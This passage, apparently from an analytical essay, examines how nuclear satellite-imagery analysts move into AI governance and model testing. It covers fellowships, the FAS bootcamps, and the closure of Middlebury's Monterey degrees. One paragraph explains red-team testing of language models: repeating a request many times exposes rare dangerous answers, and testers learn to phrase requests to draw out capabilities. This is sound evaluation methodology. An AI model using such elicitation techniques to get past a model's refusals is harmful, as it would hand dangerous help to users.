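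The choice of whom to include matters less. Lair, Ford and Hosford are missing because it isn't clear that they did imagery work before 2024. Adding them would bring the total to 16 people, ten of them nuclear analysts and still none with a main job in AI.

A fair test would also need a comparison group, such as the policy staff at the same centers. If 20 percent of imagery staff and 5 percent of policy staff went into AI governance, technical work might have made a difference, but if the shares were equal, it would not have. Policy staff are no easier to trace than technical staff, however. People also choose which kind of work to do, so someone already interested in computers might have ended up in AI anyway.

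### The route through government

At least two people in AI jobs came from senior government posts instead. The program for CNS's Asilomar conference lists Rebecca Hersman as a senior fellow at GovAI and former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that later paid for Bajema and Zarka's survey. Richard Johnson of OpenAI had been a deputy assistant secretary of defense.

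The program gives only their titles, so their work in AI has to be inferred from what former officials usually offer. Someone who has run a weapons agency knows how governments judge threats and which office can make a decision. That knowledge is useful to an AI company trying to arrange a classified test of its model, as Anthropic did with the National Nuclear Security Administration. An analyst in their twenties who can date a construction site from satellite images can't offer this, but a former agency director is unlikely to spend a week on work such as counting cooling fans. GovAI has use for both, since it employs Hersman and funded Krawec's data center study.

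Two names are too few to show that government is the main route into AI. Conferences invite senior people, and three of the four speakers on Asilomar's opening panel were former senior US officials. Such a program would probably include someone like Hersman and omit a junior analyst who had quietly joined an AI company. Of the three former officials, only Hersman had a post at an AI organization. Mallory Stewart headed the Council on Strategic Risks, and Dimitri Kusnezov had recently been a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

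### What an analyst would have to learn

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* divides an analyst's work into four steps: establishing context, collecting images, analyzing them and drawing conclusions. Krawec's work shows that collecting and analyzing images is much the same for a data center as for a reactor. An experienced analyst also has the patience for repetitive work. In *North Korea's New Old Enrichment Site* (Lewis, Stein and LaFoy, 2018), Lewis called the video search that led to Kangson exhausting.

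Context and conclusions are harder to transfer. A nuclear analyst knows that an enrichment plant needs cooling, but not how much electricity an AI chip uses, how many chips it takes to train a leading model, or why a company might rent its computers to a competitor. Without that knowledge, the analyst could correctly measure a building's power supply and still draw the wrong conclusion about the computers inside.

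Testing AI models is less familiar work for the analyst. A satellite image doesn't change between viewings, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 3 percent of its answers to a request. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal and may think the model is safe. A tester who asks 50 times has a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The tester also has to learn how to phrase requests to bring out what a model can do, how to set up a comparison with people who have only a search engine, and usually how to write enough code to run thousands of questions. The analyst's knowledge of the public literature on weapons and habit of stating confidence are still useful, but only when the test is sound.

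Fellowships can fill this gap because they provide a salary, a supervisor who knows the other field, and a project small enough to finish. Krawec took this route. A fellowship also lets the host organization find out inexpensively whether someone's skills transfer. But it works best for a person who already has half of the necessary knowledge. A few months may be enough to teach an imagery analyst how a data center is cooled, but turning a programmer into a good imagery analyst could take much longer.

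### A week of training and years of practice

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) now teaches the nuclear half of that knowledge in a short course. From July 6 to 12, 2025, it brought more than two dozen people from across the United States to Washington for its first Open Source Nuclear Analysis Bootcamp, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded. The first day covered how to evaluate sources and how analysts' biases distort their judgment. FAS then introduced Freedom of Information Act requests and tools for mapping, 3D modeling, tracking flights and checking videos.

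At the end of the week, participants worked on problems in groups. They looked for telltale features at China's nuclear test site, assessed whether Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant was running, modeled a North Korean engine test stand and calculated how much plutonium a reactor had made.

The plutonium problem shows why a week isn't enough. As a rule of thumb, a small graphite reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so a 25-megawatt reactor that runs for 250 days makes roughly 6 kilograms. That calculation takes a few minutes to learn, but the reactor's owner doesn't publish the number of days, so the analyst has to estimate it from steam, warm water and melted snow in a few dozen images, some of them cloudy. If the evidence fits anything from 200 to 300 days, the estimate runs from 5 to 7.5 kilograms. Narrowing that range takes experience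 with how the particular site looks when it is running, the sort of knowledge FAS has in mind when it warns that competence can take years.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held its second bootcamp in Montreal in 2026, in partnership with the Stanley Center. According to *Reflections from the 2026 FAS Nuclear Analysis Bootcamp*, the participants came from more than ten countries, including China, Indonesia and Kenya. They used images from Planet, and their final problems covered topics including Chinese missile units and missile facilities. The organizers put only first names on the name tags to make people less competitive and more willing to ask basic questions. FAS plans a third bootcamp for the summer of 2027.

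Neither published account mentions lessons on machine learning or on how AI models work. Someone who finished the course would know how to start investigating a reactor and could apply some of the methods to a data center, but would need to learn about AI elsewhere. The course has about 25 places a year, far too few to replace a university program.

### The end of Middlebury's degrees in Monterey

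That university program was next door to CNS. At least four of the ten CNS people in the table (Schmerler, Dill, De La Fuente and Eveleth) were students at the Middlebury Institute. Lewis taught the institute's course on open-source intelligence, and CNS hired students as research assistants. Sam Lair, for example, finished college in 2022, worked at CNS as a graduate assistant, received a master's degree in nonproliferation in 2024 and joined the center full-time. By then CNS had seen his work, and he had been able to practice on real cases for much of his degree.

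This arrangement is ending. Middlebury says its trustees voted in August 2025 to close all the in-person degree programs in Monterey and two online ones. In April 2026 the college decided to close the remaining online degrees too, and all the programs will end by the summer of 2027. CNS will continue as part of Middlebury, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna. CTEC, which tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 for OpenAI, has a less certain future, because Middlebury has committed to its affiliation with the center only through the summer of 2027.

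CNS can continue because it is one of the institute's "self-sustaining" programs, a term used in the announcement of its Vermont office (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2025). This seems to mean that it raises its own money. Middlebury College's *Senior Program Director* (2026), a job notice for CNS, lists leading fundraising among the duties, along with leading projects on export controls and sanctions, several of which may be federally funded. A center that depends on grants and contracts can keep imagery analysts only as long as someone pays for imagery analysis, and it has a good reason to move into AI if more funding is available there.

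Soka University of America, a private university in southern California, is taking over the campus. Middlebury and Soka announced exclusive talks in May 2026 and a signed agreement in August. At that time, Middlebury expected the sale to close in September. Soka University of America (2026) plans to offer the master's in nonproliferation and terrorism studies from the fall of 2027, under the name Monterey Institute of International Studies at Soka University of America. It will also continue a master's in threat intelligence.

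The degree should therefore survive, but the students and the center will belong to different universities. CNS still has an office in Monterey and could hire Soka's students, although neither university has announced an agreement. There will also be a gap in graduates, because Middlebury was accepting only exchange and certificate students in Monterey for the fall of 2026. If Soka's degree takes two years, its first graduates will finish in 2029, two years after Middlebury's last. Most of the staff who taught students to read images at CNS have left. Lewis now lectures at Stanford and may recruit students there for his team at FPRI, a think tank that offers internships but no degree program.

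CNS is looking to undergraduates at Middlebury's main campus in Vermont for part of the answer. They have worked for the center remotely since 2020, on satellite images, 3D models and data analysis, and can now work in an office with CNS staff. Undergraduates have less time and usually know less about weapons than master's students, but their college also teaches computer science. The 2018 Geo4Nonpro report had only one author with a computer science background, and that author was a Middlebury undergraduate.

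Students who come to CNS through Vermont may be more likely to learn AI policy than image analysis, unless the center hires new imagery staff to train them. Stephen Herzog, who leads the Vermont office, is a political scientist. In *Message to the Middlebury Community from CNS Director Dr. William C. Potter*, Potter (2026) described CNS as a leader on AI and weapons of mass destruction that works closely with major AI companies, though he didn't name them. He promised students courses, visiting speakers, internships and conferences at the United Nations, but didn't mention satellite imagery.
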